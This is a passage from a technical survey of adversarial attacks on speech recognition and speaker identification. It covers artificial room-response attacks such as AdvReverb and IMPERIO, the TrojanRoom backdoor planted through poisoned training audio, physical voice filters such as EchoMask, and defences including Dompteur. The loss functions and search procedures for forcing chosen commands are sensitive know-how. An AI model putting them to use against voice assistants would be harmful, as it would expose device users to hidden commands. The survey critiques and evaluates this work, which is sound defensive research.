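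Untargeted errors seem more plausible than a chosen phrase. With 128 bands and 15.6 frames per second, the 2021 filter has about 2,000 settings for each second of speech. The Kenansville attack disrupted the transcription of whole sentences with a change shorter than one frame of that filter. Producing a chosen phrase is harder because a filter cannot add a syllable during a pause. This may be less of an obstacle with Whisper, whose decoder can produce words that match nothing in the audio, but no published result here shows whether it is.

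## Software experiments with artificial room responses

The filters in the frame-by-frame attacks have responses about 16 milliseconds long, which is enough to change the tone of a voice but far too short to imitate a room. An attack that imitates a room needs longer responses with echoes. Researchers first studied such responses as an obstacle, because the room's response alters any attack played through a loudspeaker.

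### Additive attacks that have to survive a room

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) used expectation over transformation to make an additive attack survive playback. The search averaged its results over room impulse responses (RIRs) recorded in many places, with the aim of attacking many devices at once through outdoor loudspeakers or radios. A year later, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* replaced the recordings with simulated rooms.

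In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) applied the method in real rooms. They attacked Kaldi, an older type of recogniser in which a neural network estimates the speech sounds and a separate search finds the most likely words. Their program describes a box-shaped room by ten numbers: its three dimensions, the loudspeaker and microphone positions, and the reverberation time. It adjusts the attack audio for ten steps in one random simulated room, then draws another, for up to 2,000 rounds. Ten seconds of audio took about 80 minutes to prepare.

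They made 20 examples for each setting and played them five times each in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics. The word error rate (WER) in this table counts errors against the attacker's text, so a low figure means a good attack. The brackets give the number of examples that Kaldi could transcribe exactly as the attacker wanted:

| Reverberation time of the room | Simulated responses of 512 samples | Simulated responses of 8,192 samples |
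|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% (5 of 20) | 33.3% (2 of 20) |
| 0.51 s | 68.9% (1 of 20) | 42.0% (2 of 20) |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% (0 of 20) | 68.7% (2 of 20) |

At the usual 16,000 samples per second, the shorter responses last 32 milliseconds and the longer ones about half a second. The longer ones helped most in the more reverberant settings, but using them required much more noise. The speech was on average 3.2 dB louder than the perturbation, compared with 7.6 dB for the short responses. When Schönherr and colleagues also hid the noise by psychoacoustic masking, at most two of the 20 examples worked. One example without masking succeeded from outside an office, through an open door.

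Examples optimised for rooms like the real one did worse than those optimised over all kinds of rooms, with a WER of 65.0% against 42.2%. Ettenhofer and colleagues, however, found that matching the reverberation time improved the attack on another recogniser. They also found that simulated responses from a single room worked about as well as responses from 32 or 128 rooms, and suggest that the positions of the loudspeaker and the listener matter more than the room. That would fit the earlier calculation in which a few centimetres of movement shifted the dips in the spectrum by 100 Hz.

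Newer recognisers are still vulnerable. Protopopov attacked wav2vec 2.0 using over 700 simulated rooms, each with a sofa-shaped block and one curtained wall. Every step of the search used all the rooms at once. In the best setting, the recogniser returned the chosen text in 4 of 10 playings of one clip from a small portable loudspeaker to a laptop. Without the simulated rooms, it never returned the chosen text, and almost nine in ten words were wrong. Masking unexpectedly made the attack more reliable, but it raised the computing time from 1 hour to 11.5 hours, and people still heard noise in the recording.

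An attack that only has to make the transcript wrong can tolerate more distortion from the room. Jin and colleagues used 615 measured RIRs to prepare AudioShield for playback, and it succeeded over the air in 69% of cases. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which resynthesises the speech, still caused a WER of 78.23% when played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones. Resynthesis without the attack loss gave a WER of 6.6%, so the errors came from the search rather than the vocoder.

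### One response for each stretch of speech

A room's response can spoil an attack, but in *AdvReverb*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) use the response as the attack. They start with speech that sounds as if it were recorded in a room, then adjust the room's response until the recogniser outputs a chosen text.

The gradient is calculated almost as it is for an additive attack. If x is the dry speech and r′ the adjustable response, the output is x′(n) = Σₘ r′(m) x(n − m). Raising r′(m) slightly therefore changes the output at sample n in proportion to x(n − m). The recogniser's gradient gives the effect of each output sample on the loss, and the program weights these effects by x(n − m) and adds them up over n to find how to adjust each r′(m).

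A single response for the whole sentence would give the attacker little control over individual words, according to Chen and colleagues. They therefore give each short stretch of speech its own response:

1. A program called a forced aligner takes the recording and its correct transcript and works out when each phoneme (speech sound) begins and ends. In the phrase "a golden future and a happy life", for example, it places the "g" between 0.25 and 0.41 seconds.
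2. The attack program joins neighbouring short phonemes, so that every segment is longer than the response it will receive.
3. Each segment starts with a copy of the same measured RIR, cut short and scaled to a fixed energy.
4. The program convolves each segment with its own copy and fades neighbouring segments into each other over 10 milliseconds, which prevents clicks.
5. It runs the recogniser on the result, adjusts all the responses by gradient descent and repeats, 3,000 times for an attack on transcription.

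Chen and colleagues give the response length as 0.1 seconds when explaining the method but 0.2 seconds when describing the experiments. Both are much shorter than the half-second tail of an ordinary room, but long enough to include early reflections and some late reverberation.

The loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + α (L_ir + L_ae)

L_ir = (1/K) Σₖ ‖r − r′ₖ‖₂

L_ae = ‖x ∗ r − x′‖₂

Here r is the measured response, r′ₖ the response for segment k, and K the number of segments. L_adv is the recogniser's training loss, calculated for the attacker's text. L_ir keeps each response close to the measured one, and L_ae keeps the finished sound close to ordinary reverberant speech. If the weight α is very large, all the responses stay equal to r and the result is ordinary reverberant speech. As α gets smaller, the responses can differ more from r and from one another.

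Each response is a fixed filter, and applying a different one to each segment makes the overall filter vary over time. In the notation used earlier, h(t, j) = r′ₖ(j) whenever t lies in segment k. At a boundary, h changes from r′ₖ to r′ₖ₊₁ within 10 milliseconds. With segments of about 0.2 seconds, this happens up to five times a second, close to the rate of syllables. Subtracting an average over the sentence would remove at most what the responses have in common.

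AdvReverb holds the RIR fixed during each segment and then switches it, whereas a person walking at 1 metre per second changes the RIR continuously and covers only 1 centimetre in 10 milliseconds. The way the segments join also seems to cut off the echoes of one segment soon after the next begins, although in a room they would ring on. Most of the switches fall at the boundaries between speech sounds, where the spectrum changes anyway, which may make them harder to hear.

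AdvReverb can also adjust far more numbers than the frame-by-frame filter of O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues. A 0.2-second response has 3,200 samples, and almost five segments fit in each second of speech, so the search can set up to about 16,000 numbers per second. That is as many as an additive attack can set, while the earlier filter has 2,000. Because the form of AdvReverb's filter hardly restricts the attack, the method relies on the two penalties to keep the sound natural.

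### A chosen command from wav2vec 2.0

In the main transcription test, Chen and colleagues ran a targeted white-box attack on a version of wav2vec 2.0 with a WER of 1.9% on clean speech, using 120 LibriSpeech utterances. The recogniser output the attacker's chosen command in 95% of cases. The same method succeeded in 99% of cases against a keyword spotter and 97% against a speaker identification system. Results were similar across the five target commands they tried.

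These results are the most direct evidence that filtering speech can force a chosen transcript. An unoptimised room could not have produced them. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) convolved 1,600 clean utterances with real RIRs and found that reverberation raised the WER by 2.31 percentage points for Whisper large-v3 and by 15.50 points for Whisper tiny. Reverberation makes a recogniser miss or confuse words, but there is no reason for it to turn a sentence from an audiobook into a particular command.

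The 95% success rate is partly a choice, however, because Chen and colleagues lowered α until the attack succeeded in at least about 95% of cases, then measured the distortion. They did the same for three additive attacks, so all four have similar success rates by design. The results therefore show how much distortion an attack needs to reach a given success rate. Of the three tasks, transcription required the most distortion.

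Over a range from 0.05 to 0.30 seconds, longer responses made the attack more successful but the sound worse. Starting from a room response with weaker reverberation also led to more successes but poorer predicted sound quality. The finished responses differed from the measured one mostly in the weak late part, and the strong early reflections hardly changed.

That pattern fits how listeners behave in real rooms, where they seem to judge the amount of late sound and pay little attention to its exact structure. An attacker may therefore be able to rearrange the late part without anyone noticing. Nobody has tested this explanation on AdvReverb. A researcher could do so by optimising only the late part in one group of clips and only the early part in another, then comparing success rates and listeners' ratings.

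Chen and colleagues also do not report results for a single optimised response applied to the whole sentence. Their reason for using many responses is plausible, but without this comparison it is unclear how much changing the response over time adds to the attack's effect. A fixed response of 0.2 seconds might already cause many untargeted errors.

The recogniser received all of these clips as files. Chen and colleagues discuss attacks through a loudspeaker and played clips through one for their listeners, but they report no transcripts of clips re-recorded with a microphone. A second room would add its own response, and the search described above does not average over such rooms. Protopopov's additive attack failed completely without that averaging. A convolutional attack might do better or worse, and the 95% does not measure success for playback.

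### Black-box attacks on music

When they cannot access a system's gradients, Chen and colleagues estimate them by adding 50 different faint noises to the sound and querying the system with each version. They average the noises, weighted by the system's numerical output, to find a direction that helps the attack, then use it to calculate how to adjust the room response. Their printed formula combines the estimated gradient with r′, but the chain rule requires the original sound x, so r′ is probably a misprint.

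The black-box version succeeded in 73% of cases against speech recognition, 93% against keyword spotting and 100% against speaker identification. Each example took between 2,300 and 63,103 queries and about 30 to 400 seconds. A commercial service could notice or charge for that many queries. The method also needs a numerical score, which a service that returns only text would not provide.

More importantly, these experiments filtered music, not speech. Chen and colleagues chose music so they could compare their attack with KENKU, an additive black-box attack designed for music. KENKU needed only about 10 queries to tune one setting and 13 seconds per example. At a similar success rate, KENKU's audio had a higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) but did worse on two measures meant to reflect human hearing. A song that a recogniser transcribes as a command is a security problem, but it contains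 no spoken sentence that a bystander could understand and the recogniser could get wrong. The 73% figure should therefore not be used as an estimate for black-box attacks that filter speech.

### Two signal-to-noise ratios for one attack

When AdvReverb attacks transcription, its SNR is either 18.7 dB or below −4 dB, depending on the recording used for comparison. The lower figure compares the attack with the original dry speech. At −4 dB, the difference between the two waveforms has about 1.6 times the amplitude of the speech. Most of this difference comes from adding reverberation of any kind, since the unoptimised RIR gives similarly low figures.

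The higher figure compares the attack with the same speech after convolution with the unoptimised RIR. Here the difference has about 12% of the amplitude of the reverberant speech. This is the better measure of what the search added, and it means that one can also describe AdvReverb as an additive attack on speech that was already reverberant:

x′ = x ∗ r + d

where d is a faint signal derived from the speech. The SNR for d was 30.3 dB in the attack on keyword spotting and 29.1 dB in the attack on speaker identification, so d was more than three times as strong for transcription.

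Chen and colleagues call the comparison with reverberant speech the fair one, and it is fair for judging whether the attack resembles a room. But they then compare the attack with additive attacks on dry speech. Reverberation fills the pauses in which people most easily notice noise, so it might hide an additive perturbation as well. The study lacks a control that applies an ordinary additive attack to the reverberant speech x ∗ r at the same success rate. If listeners noticed that attack no more often than AdvReverb, the reverberant carrier, rather than the convolutional form, would explain why AdvReverb is hard to notice.

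The 18.7 dB figure is an SNR, so it does not measure whether people hear the change. Chen and colleagues also used PESQ, a standard program that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality on a scale up to about 4.5. With ordinary reverberant speech as the reference, AdvReverb scored 3.11 in the attack on transcription. PESQ was designed for telephone speech, and its accuracy on adversarial reverberation is untested, so the listening test is stronger evidence.

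### What thirty listeners rated

Thirty students and university staff aged 18 to 48 each rated 96 clips, some played from a loudspeaker half a metre away and others through earphones. They scored each clip from 0 to 100 for how likely they thought it was to be a noisy adversarial example rather than a clean recording.

Chen and colleagues summarize the scores with an equal error rate. A clip counts as an attack if its score is above a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off wrongly flags fewer natural clips but misses more attacks. The equal error rate is the share of natural clips wrongly flagged at the cut-off where the same share of attacks is missed. It is 0 if the scores separate the clips perfectly and 0.5 if they are no better than guessing.

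| Attack | Clips used for comparison | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, with a limit on the largest sample | Originals | 0.07 |
| Additive, with a penalty on total energy | Originals | 0.06 |
| Additive, with psychoacoustic masking | Originals | 0.28 |
| AdvReverb | Speech and music with natural reverberation | 0.37 |

The introduction to *AdvReverb* gives the last figure as 0.33 instead of 0.37, without explaining the difference. At 0.37, a cut-off that makes the two error rates equal would catch 63 of 100 attacks and wrongly flag 37 of 100 natural clips; at 0.33, it would catch 67 and wrongly flag 33. On either figure, listeners did poorly but better than chance, so the conclusion that the attack succeeds "without being detected by humans" is too strong. Listeners did better, with an equal error rate of 0.22, against a version designed to pass through the defensive filter Dompteur.

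The table also makes AdvReverb look better relative to masking than it should. Listeners had to distinguish the additive attacks from originals without added reverberation, but they had to distinguish AdvReverb from other reverberant clips, which is probably harder. The question was also about noise, so someone who noticed an odd echo but no noise could reasonably give a low score.

The results in the table also appear to combine clips from all three tasks. The attacks on transcription changed the sound most, so people may detect them more easily than the overall figure suggests. However, the listeners knew that some clips were attacks, unlike a person who overhears an echoing voice in daily life.

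A larger gap is that the listeners never reported which words they heard. An attack on transcription matters only if people still understand the original sentence, and a score for suspicious noise does not measure that. Reverberation can also make people hear "stir" as "sir", and AdvReverb adjusts it around individual speech sounds. A test would have one group of listeners write down the words in the attacked clips and another group do the same for clips with the unoptimised RIR. Without such a test, AdvReverb shows that a machine can output a chosen command from speech that listeners often accept as natural, but not how many of the original words they would identify correctly.

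### Room responses against other systems

Chen and Lu's group had first used a convolutional perturbation to protect speakers' identities. *Privacy-Utility Balanced Voice De-Identification Using Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) applies a single fixed response to each utterance, starting from a measured RIR and optimising it to move the voice's embedding away from the user's and towards another person's. With white-box access, this prevented four speaker identification systems from recognising the user in 98.5% to 100% of cases. On the same 2,189 utterances, the WER of a separate speech recogniser rose from 2.8% to between 3.4% and 6.9%, depending on which identification system the response was meant to fool. An ordinary room might cause about the same increase, and the unoptimised RIR was not tested, so the effect of the optimisation cannot be separated from that of the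 reverberation. Like VoiceBlock, the system shows that a filter can hide a voice while leaving most words recognisable to a machine. Fifty listeners judged the altered clips to be original 45% of the time, and the most common complaint about the rest was obvious reverberation.

*Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes TrojanRoom, which uses the response of a real room to trigger a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The attacker estimates the room's size, materials and reverberation time, and a neural network generates matching RIRs. The attacker then convolves some of the training examples with these RIRs and mislabels them. When someone later speaks normally in that room, its reverberation triggers the backdoor. With speech played through a loudspeaker, the attack succeeded in more than 92% of cases against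 systems that recognise 10 or 35 spoken commands, and in more than 97% against speaker recognition. With five live speakers, average success rates for commands ranged from 43% to 95%. None of the systems transcribed sentences, and the attacker never optimises the filter for a given recording. The trigger worked from most of 41 positions in one room, so the models had probably learned the general character of the reverberation rather than one exact pattern of echoes. Up to ten people walking about reduced the success rate slightly, but rearranging all the furniture reduced it greatly. Listeners flagged 22% of the reverberant clips as tampered with, compared with 50% to 87% of clips with additive triggers.

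*CLEARMASK* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial room response to stop people from cloning a voice. The method removes a few frequencies from the recording, alters its sound texture, and then convolves it with an optimised response. The response lasts at most 30 milliseconds, because people hear later reflections as separate echoes. The search for it uses several voice-cloning models together, so that the protection also works on other models. With the reverberation step alone, a speaker verification system rejected 83.5% to 95.0% of the cloned voices from three models not used in the search, compared with 4.2% to 11.3% without protection. All three steps together raised this to at least 99.8%. Attackers who knew the method and tried to remove the reverberation still failed to clone the voice, but Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the other two steps, which cannot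 be reversed. A live version prepares one fixed response from 150 seconds of a person's speech and uses it for everything that person says. Protection against transcription during a call would also need a response that works for sentences nobody has spoken yet. This result does not show whether such a response exists, because cloning depends on the character of a voice, which stays much the same from sentence to sentence.

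### Choosing the path of a moving talker

AdvReverb does not require its responses to match a possible room, or its switches between them to match a possible movement. An attacker could avoid both problems by using a simulator to compute the responses and choosing only the talker's path. No published study appears to have done this against a speech recogniser. The closest work is FFASR, in which Saini and colleagues simulate moving talkers but set each path in advance rather than adjusting it to cause errors.

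The search would look for a path p, a series of positions in a room, that minimises

L(f(hₚ ∗ x), target)

where hₚ is the changing filter that the path produces and f is the recogniser. For an untargeted attack it would instead maximise the loss for the correct text. The positions would have to stay inside the room, and successive ones could lie no further apart than a person can walk in the time between them. In the image-source method, which IMPERIO's simulator uses, the delay of each echo varies smoothly with the talker's position. An attacker could therefore calculate gradients for the path, at least in simple rooms.

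Such an attack could adjust only about 31 numbers per second, the two floor coordinates of each position at FFASR's rate of 15.6 positions per second, compared with up to 16,000 for AdvReverb. That seems too few to produce a chosen command, but it might be enough to cause untargeted errors. The result would sound like speech in a room to the extent that the simulator is accurate, but listeners would still have to confirm that they understood the words.

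A simpler experiment, without gradients, would be to simulate the same sentence along a thousand random paths through one room, transcribe every version, and compare the worst WER with the average. If the two were close, an attacker would gain little by choosing the talker's path. If a few paths ruined the transcript, the 1 to 3 points that movement added on average in FFASR would understate the risk. The paths would have to stay at similar distances from the microphone, because otherwise the worst ones might just be those that lead away from it.

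A person would find it hard to walk a damaging path exactly, so the search for one would have to average over small deviations from it, as searches for additive attacks average over rooms. An attacker who supplies a file avoids this problem because the software can apply the exact filter.

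## Experiments with physical filters

A solid object in the path of a voice can filter it without software. Its cavities strengthen some frequencies and weaken others before the sound reaches a microphone, so it works even when someone else controls the recording device. VoiceBlock cannot help in that situation because it runs on the user's own device. But the designer of a physical filter has to choose its shape before anyone speaks, and so cannot fit it to one sentence, as a gradient search can with a digital filter.

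### Masks, tubes and a coiled channel

Face masks filter speech, although they aren't designed to mislead speech recognition. *Acoustic effects of medical, cloth, and transparent face masks on speech signals* (2020) found that all the masks it tested weakened frequencies above 1 kHz, by amounts that depended heavily on the material. *Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (2020) studied the effect of masks on automated systems, using recordings from a language test. A classifier could tell with almost 80% accuracy whether a test-taker was wearing a mask, but the masks did not affect speech recognition performance.

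A tube colours the voice more strongly. The air in a tube that is open at both ends resonates at

fₙ = n · c/(2L), n = 1, 2, 3, …

where L is the tube's length and c the speed of sound. A tube of 34.3 cm resonates at about 500, 1,000 and 1,500 Hz, and one half as long at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 Hz. The tube's width and the mouth at one end shift these values somewhat. The resonances combine with those of the throat and mouth, so a different tube gives the speaker a different voice.

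In *Tubes Among Us*, Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2023) used this effect against speaker identification. People could reliably pass as someone else by speaking through a tube, at little cost and without computing a perturbation. The attack also extends to related tasks such as liveness detection, which checks that a voice comes from a live person and not a loudspeaker. A tube suits that purpose because a live person is speaking. The attack does not aim to change the transcript, and the tube's response stays constant throughout the sentence.

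Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, built a fixed acoustic metamaterial filter to protect voice assistants from adversarial commands, mainly using a coiled resin channel 28.5 mm long. The channel resonates at about 3,000 Hz, where its length is a quarter of the wavelength, and amplifies sound between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, by up to 37.6 times in simulation. Phones and smart speakers fitted with the device still recognised every ordinary command in the test, whether from synthetic voices or from 20 volunteers. Short, familiar commands such as "Play music" are easier to recognise than free speech, but the result suggests that a strong change in one frequency band need not prevent recognition.

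The three researchers concede that a device with fixed bands is ineffective against attacks that adapt to it. A year later, they and a colleague described a device whose response is supposed to change.

### How EchoMask works

*Before the Mic* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents EchoMask, a 3D-printed microphone attachment that hides who is speaking. It is for people who give talks or interviews through equipment they do not control. The paper assumes an eavesdropper who may control the microphone and all its software, knows how EchoMask works and can collect hours of recordings, but cannot remove the attachment while someone is speaking.

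The device disturbs roughly 300 to 700 Hz. This range contains much of the first formant, the lowest of the spectral peaks that the throat and mouth produce. Ning and colleagues argue that the first formant reveals a lot about the speaker, while the words depend mainly on the higher formants and on context. Both claims are open to question. The first formant also helps to distinguish vowels, and the same researchers had written in *MetaGuardian* that speech clarity depends primarily on the first two formants. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) found that information about the speaker is spread over a broad low and middle range. A speaker-verification model kept improving as the recordings retained more bandwidth, up to about 7.5 kHz.

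Each unit of EchoMask has a central cavity surrounded by smaller ones. The largest dimension listed is 49.5 mm, although a sound wave at 500 Hz is 69 cm long. Near its resonance the unit multiplies the sound energy by

G(f) = A / ((f₀ − f)² + γ²)

where f₀ is the resonance frequency, A reflects how strongly the side cavities act on the central one, and γ represents losses and sets the width of the peak. The simulated gain reaches 73 times. That figure describes energy concentrated in a small region of the structure, so it may not be the boost that the microphone picks up.

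A single unit works best when the speaker faces it. In simulation, its gain fell to about half when the speaker turned 90 degrees to either side. Ning and colleagues therefore tried every orientation for a second unit and then for a third, and chose units at 0, −120 and 120 degrees.

The changing part is a telescopic block that slides inside a cavity. If u is the length of the block, the resonance moves to

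f₀(u) ≈ c′/(L₀ − ku)

where c′ is the effective speed of sound inside the structure, L₀ its effective size without the block, and k a constant that depends on the geometry. A longer block fills more of the cavity and so raises the resonance. Small movements by the user are supposed to shift the block at random, without a battery or a motor.

### Hidden voices and readable words

Sixteen volunteers read a 650-word passage aloud, which took about seven minutes. The eight microphones were two hand-held models, two on flexible stands and four smartphones. Ning and colleagues compared the protected recordings with the original voices using five speaker-verification systems and counted a mismatch if the similarity score was below 0.25. Each condition had 30 trials.

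| Condition | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Each of the eight microphones | above 95% |
| Men, and speakers aged 40 or over | above 95% |
| Women, and speakers under 40 | above 90% |
| Speech from 60 to 85 dB | above 90% |
| Speaker turned by 90°, with the three-unit layout | above 90% |
| Speaker turned by 90°, without it | about 30% |
| Walking at 2.5 metres per second | above 90% |
| Wind at 6 metres per second | above 90% |

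The device therefore disrupts ordinary speaker verification in many conditions. The disturbance stayed strong when the speaker turned or walked, but this does not show that movement makes it unpredictable, since a fixed filter that worked equally well from every angle would produce the same results.

Google's speech recogniser got more than 95% of the words right across the microphones and five different texts. Ning and colleagues report this word accuracy instead of WER, which was probably around 5% or lower unless the recogniser inserted many extra words. By either measure, EchoMask left the transcript almost intact, as it is designed to do.

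Listeners gave the protected speech average scores above 4 out of 5 for intelligibility, clarity and naturalness. The paper reports 50 listeners in its results but 10 in its description of the measure. It describes only ratings and doesn't describe any check of which words people heard.

### Three playbacks

To test the randomness, Ning and colleagues played the same speech sample three times from the same device, moving the receiving microphone slightly each time. The three spectrograms differed visibly, and the centre of the amplified band shifted a little. They take this to confirm that the sliding block works.

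Even without a block, a microphone in a room would give three different spectrograms. *An Efficient Parameterization of the Room Transfer Function* (2015) describes the response between a source and a receiver as extremely sensitive to the position of either. The test therefore needed a second set of playbacks with the block glued in place. If those spectrograms had differed as much as the first set, the block's movement would have contributed nothing to the differences.

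The test also compares separate playbacks, whereas a filter that resists correction has to change while someone is talking. If the block slips once and then stays still for a minute, the filter is fixed for that minute and the eavesdropper can estimate it again. Ning and colleagues do not report how often or how fast the block moves. Someone holding the microphone may well keep the block moving, but a microphone on a table stand does not turn with the speaker, so its block may hardly move.

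The effect also depends on how far the block shifts the resonance. Ning and colleagues write that the resonance stays within "the target 50Hz band", which could be a misprint for 500 Hz. If 50 Hz is correct and the peak is 400 Hz wide at half its maximum, as the target range suggests, the formula for G(f) shows that a 50 Hz shift changes the level at any frequency by about 1 dB at most. A correction for the average response would then remove nearly all of the disturbance. If the peak is only 50 Hz wide, the same shift can change the level by nearly 8 dB, and a fixed correction would leave much more of the disturbance behind. The small variation in the three playbacks fits a modest shift, but how much a fixed correction would remove depends on the width of the peak at the microphone.

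Ning and colleagues describe the device in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They say its response varies unpredictably, but they defend their small sample by calling the device a "deterministic physical system" whose geometry and materials determine its response.

### What an informed eavesdropper could try

Ning and colleagues assume an eavesdropper who knows the device's design and tries to compensate for it, but do not test the device against one. They suggest that piezoelectric parts, which change shape when a voltage is applied, could later strengthen it against highly adaptive attacks.

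Estimating a fixed device is not difficult in principle. *Spectral Denoising for Microphone Classification* (2022) uses such an estimate to identify the microphone that made a recording. For each frame, the method estimates how the speech alone would have looked, subtracts this from the recording on a logarithmic scale, and averages the differences:

Ĥ(f) = (1/N) Σₗ (Xₗ(f) − Ŝₗ(f))

Here Xₗ is the recorded level in frame l, Ŝₗ is the estimated level of the speech, and N is the number of frames. If each estimate is typically wrong by 10 dB, but the errors are independent and average out to zero, averaging over 400 frames reduces the error to 0.5 dB. A seven-minute talk contains far more than 400 frames. If the device's response changes over time, the same formula gives only the average response.

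An eavesdropper may be able to identify the speaker without undoing the filter. They could ignore everything below 1,000 Hz and train a verifier on the rest, which still carries information about the speaker. They could also print a copy of EchoMask, play known recordings of the target through it and compare the results with the protected speech. The mismatch test only compares protected speech with original voices. With VoiceBlock, filtering the stored examples in the same way as the protected speech was enough to expose most of the speakers it had hidden.

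The closest evidence on how fixed and random changes work against an informed opponent comes from software rather than physical filters. *Speaker anonymisation using the McAdams coefficient* (Patino, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that disguises voices by moving their formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. The program finds the formants in each frame, writes each frequency as an angle φ (in radians, where π is half the sampling rate) and replaces φ with φ^α. With α = 0.8 and 16,000 samples per second, a formant at 500 Hz moves up to about 690 Hz, while formants above roughly 2,500 Hz move down.

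Patino and colleagues measured protection by the equal error rate of a speaker-verification system, where 50% means guessing. According to *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (2021), the disguise raised the rate from 3% to 26% against an opponent unaware of it, but an informed opponent brought the rate back down to 5%. Patino and colleagues then drew α at random. Even when the opponent retrained the verifier on disguised speech, the error rate was 22.6% with α between 0.8 and 0.9, and 37.5% with α between 0.5 and 0.9. The range from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the formants no further than a fixed α of 0.8, so the improvement probably comes from the randomness rather than a stronger disguise.

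How often α changes also seems to matter. *Long-Term Conversation Analysis* (2024) summarises earlier results as showing strong protection when each utterance gets a new value, but only modest protection when each speaker keeps one. This does not quite match the description by Patino and colleagues, who say they used one value per speaker, drawn separately for the stored and the test recordings. Neither study varied α within a sentence.

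These results support the idea behind EchoMask, that a changing response is harder to learn than a fixed one, but they do not show that a block sliding by a few millimetres changes the response enough. An experiment could settle this by recording the same people with the block locked and with it free, and letting an eavesdropper train on both sets.

### What a device against transcription would need

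The same software experiment is much less encouraging for hiding words. With α between 0.5 and 0.9, the recogniser's WER rose from 8.45% to 45%. After Patino and colleagues retrained it on disguised speech, the WER fell to 9.6%, although the retrained verifier still confused the speakers. A random change can hide who is speaking because the opponent no longer knows which voice produced the result, but a recogniser doesn't need to identify the voice to find the words.

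Speech recognisers kept working when masks weakened speech above 1 kHz, when *MetaGuardian* amplified 2 to 4 kHz and when EchoMask disturbed 300 to 700 Hz. A device that degrades transcription would therefore have to do more than shift one resonance at random. It would probably have to disturb several of these ranges at once, with parts that move separately so that the bands do not all rise and fall together.

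The parts would also have to move at the right rate. *Importance of Different Temporal Modulations of Speech* (2022) found that the changes in speech are most informative at 3 to 6 Hz, so a loose block would have to swing several times a second for as long as the person speaks. A person walking with the microphone, at about two steps a second, might swing the block at close to that rate, but a person sitting at a table would not.

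Even then, a loose block moves randomly, and the ordinary movement in FFASR did little harm to transcripts. A designer could instead search for cavity shapes that do the most damage on average over many sentences and block positions. Powered parts could also move in a harmful pattern. Either design might produce untargeted errors, but forcing a chosen phrase is far less plausible because the device has no information about what the person is about to say.

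A device that scrambles the changes at 3 to 6 Hz would put intelligibility at greater risk than EchoMask does, because listeners rely on those changes too. It would have to damage cues that matter more to the machine than to listeners.

*VoiceSecure* (Shahid, 2024) uses a powered microphone module built around a small Raspberry Pi computer. The module removes faint parts of the speech, reverses very short stretches, adds echoes, and briefly alters pitch and formants. An automatic search sets the strength of each change to hinder speaker verification and transcription while preserving predicted intelligibility. The module caused a higher WER than common background noises did, but only against DeepSpeech, an older recogniser. Shahid measured intelligibility with a computed score and reports no test with listeners. A passive object could add echoes and shift resonances, but it could not reverse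 a stretch of speech, because that requires storing the sound first. It would have fewer ways to disrupt a recogniser without affecting listeners, so one strong enough to defeat a current recogniser would probably also make the speech harder for people to follow.

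## Experiments with defences

Most defences for speech recognisers are designed for attacks that add a faint signal to the speech. They remove that signal, mask it with noise or look for signs of it. A time-varying filter can alter the waveform far more than a faint added signal does, and it leaves no separate signal to remove, so results on additive attacks may not apply to filter attacks.

The direct evidence for transcription comes from two defences that Chen and colleagues tested against AdvReverb, their attack that gives each stretch of speech its own artificial room response. They tested each defence against the original attack and against an adaptive attack optimised with knowledge of the defence.

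### Cutting high frequencies and fine detail

The simplest defences remove parts of the recording that a recogniser doesn't need but that the attack may depend on. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above a cut-off. Resampling to a lower rate has much the same effect, and lossy compression removes detail that listeners are unlikely to notice.

Wong and Shen (2025, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*) tested a low-pass filter on the smallest English Whisper model. Their attack puts a learned sound of 0.64 seconds before the speech, which makes Whisper end the transcript before writing anything. Without a defence, every transcript was empty. With the filter's cut-off at 6,500 Hz, 37% were empty, and about a third of the attack's effect remained by all four of their measures. Mu-law compression, which telephone systems use to store samples in fewer bits, did not weaken the attack.

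The filter left the WER on ordinary speech unchanged, but that WER was already 57%, so the test is weak evidence of how much the filter would harm a recogniser that works well. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a low-pass filter raised the WER of the larger Whisper small on clean speech from 4.75% to 6.45%. Wong and Shen also found that a cut-off of 5,000 Hz, which removes more of the sound, protected less than one of 6,500 Hz. They ran most settings only once, so this could be chance.

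Neither experiment used a filter attack. A low-pass filter is a fixed filter, so it only adds a constant to the log level of each band. Well below the cut-off, that constant is close to zero and the attacker's changes pass through unchanged. An attacker who knows the cut-off can confine all the changes to frequencies below it, which carry most of the information about the words.

### Removing what people cannot hear

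Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, accept that attacks on a recogniser will always exist and try to make them audible. Their program uses a model of hearing to calculate the threshold H(t, f) below which a listener would miss a sound at time t and frequency f. It then multiplies the spectrum of the recording by a mask:

M(t, f) = 0 if S(t, f) ≤ H(t, f) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

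S is the level of the recording, and raising Φ removes more of the recording. A second step discards frequencies outside the range of the voice, roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained the Kaldi recogniser on this processed speech so that it could recognise words without the removed parts.

Eisenhofer and colleagues then attacked the defended recogniser with full knowledge of the defence and no limit on loudness. The attacks still worked, but they contained 24.33 dB of added noise on average, and 355 listeners in a test could easily tell them from clean speech. The recogniser stayed accurate on ordinary speech. With very aggressive filtering, they found no working attack, but accuracy on ordinary speech dropped.

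This approach suits attacks that have to stay inaudible, but AdvReverb's reverberation is meant to be heard and mistaken for that of a room. When Chen and colleagues applied Dompteur, the success rate of the unadapted attack fell below 50%, then towards zero as they raised Φ. But the filtering also pushed the WER on ordinary speech above 50%, which makes the recogniser useless. The adaptive attack kept a success rate above 80% even at Φ = 8, the most aggressive setting mentioned.

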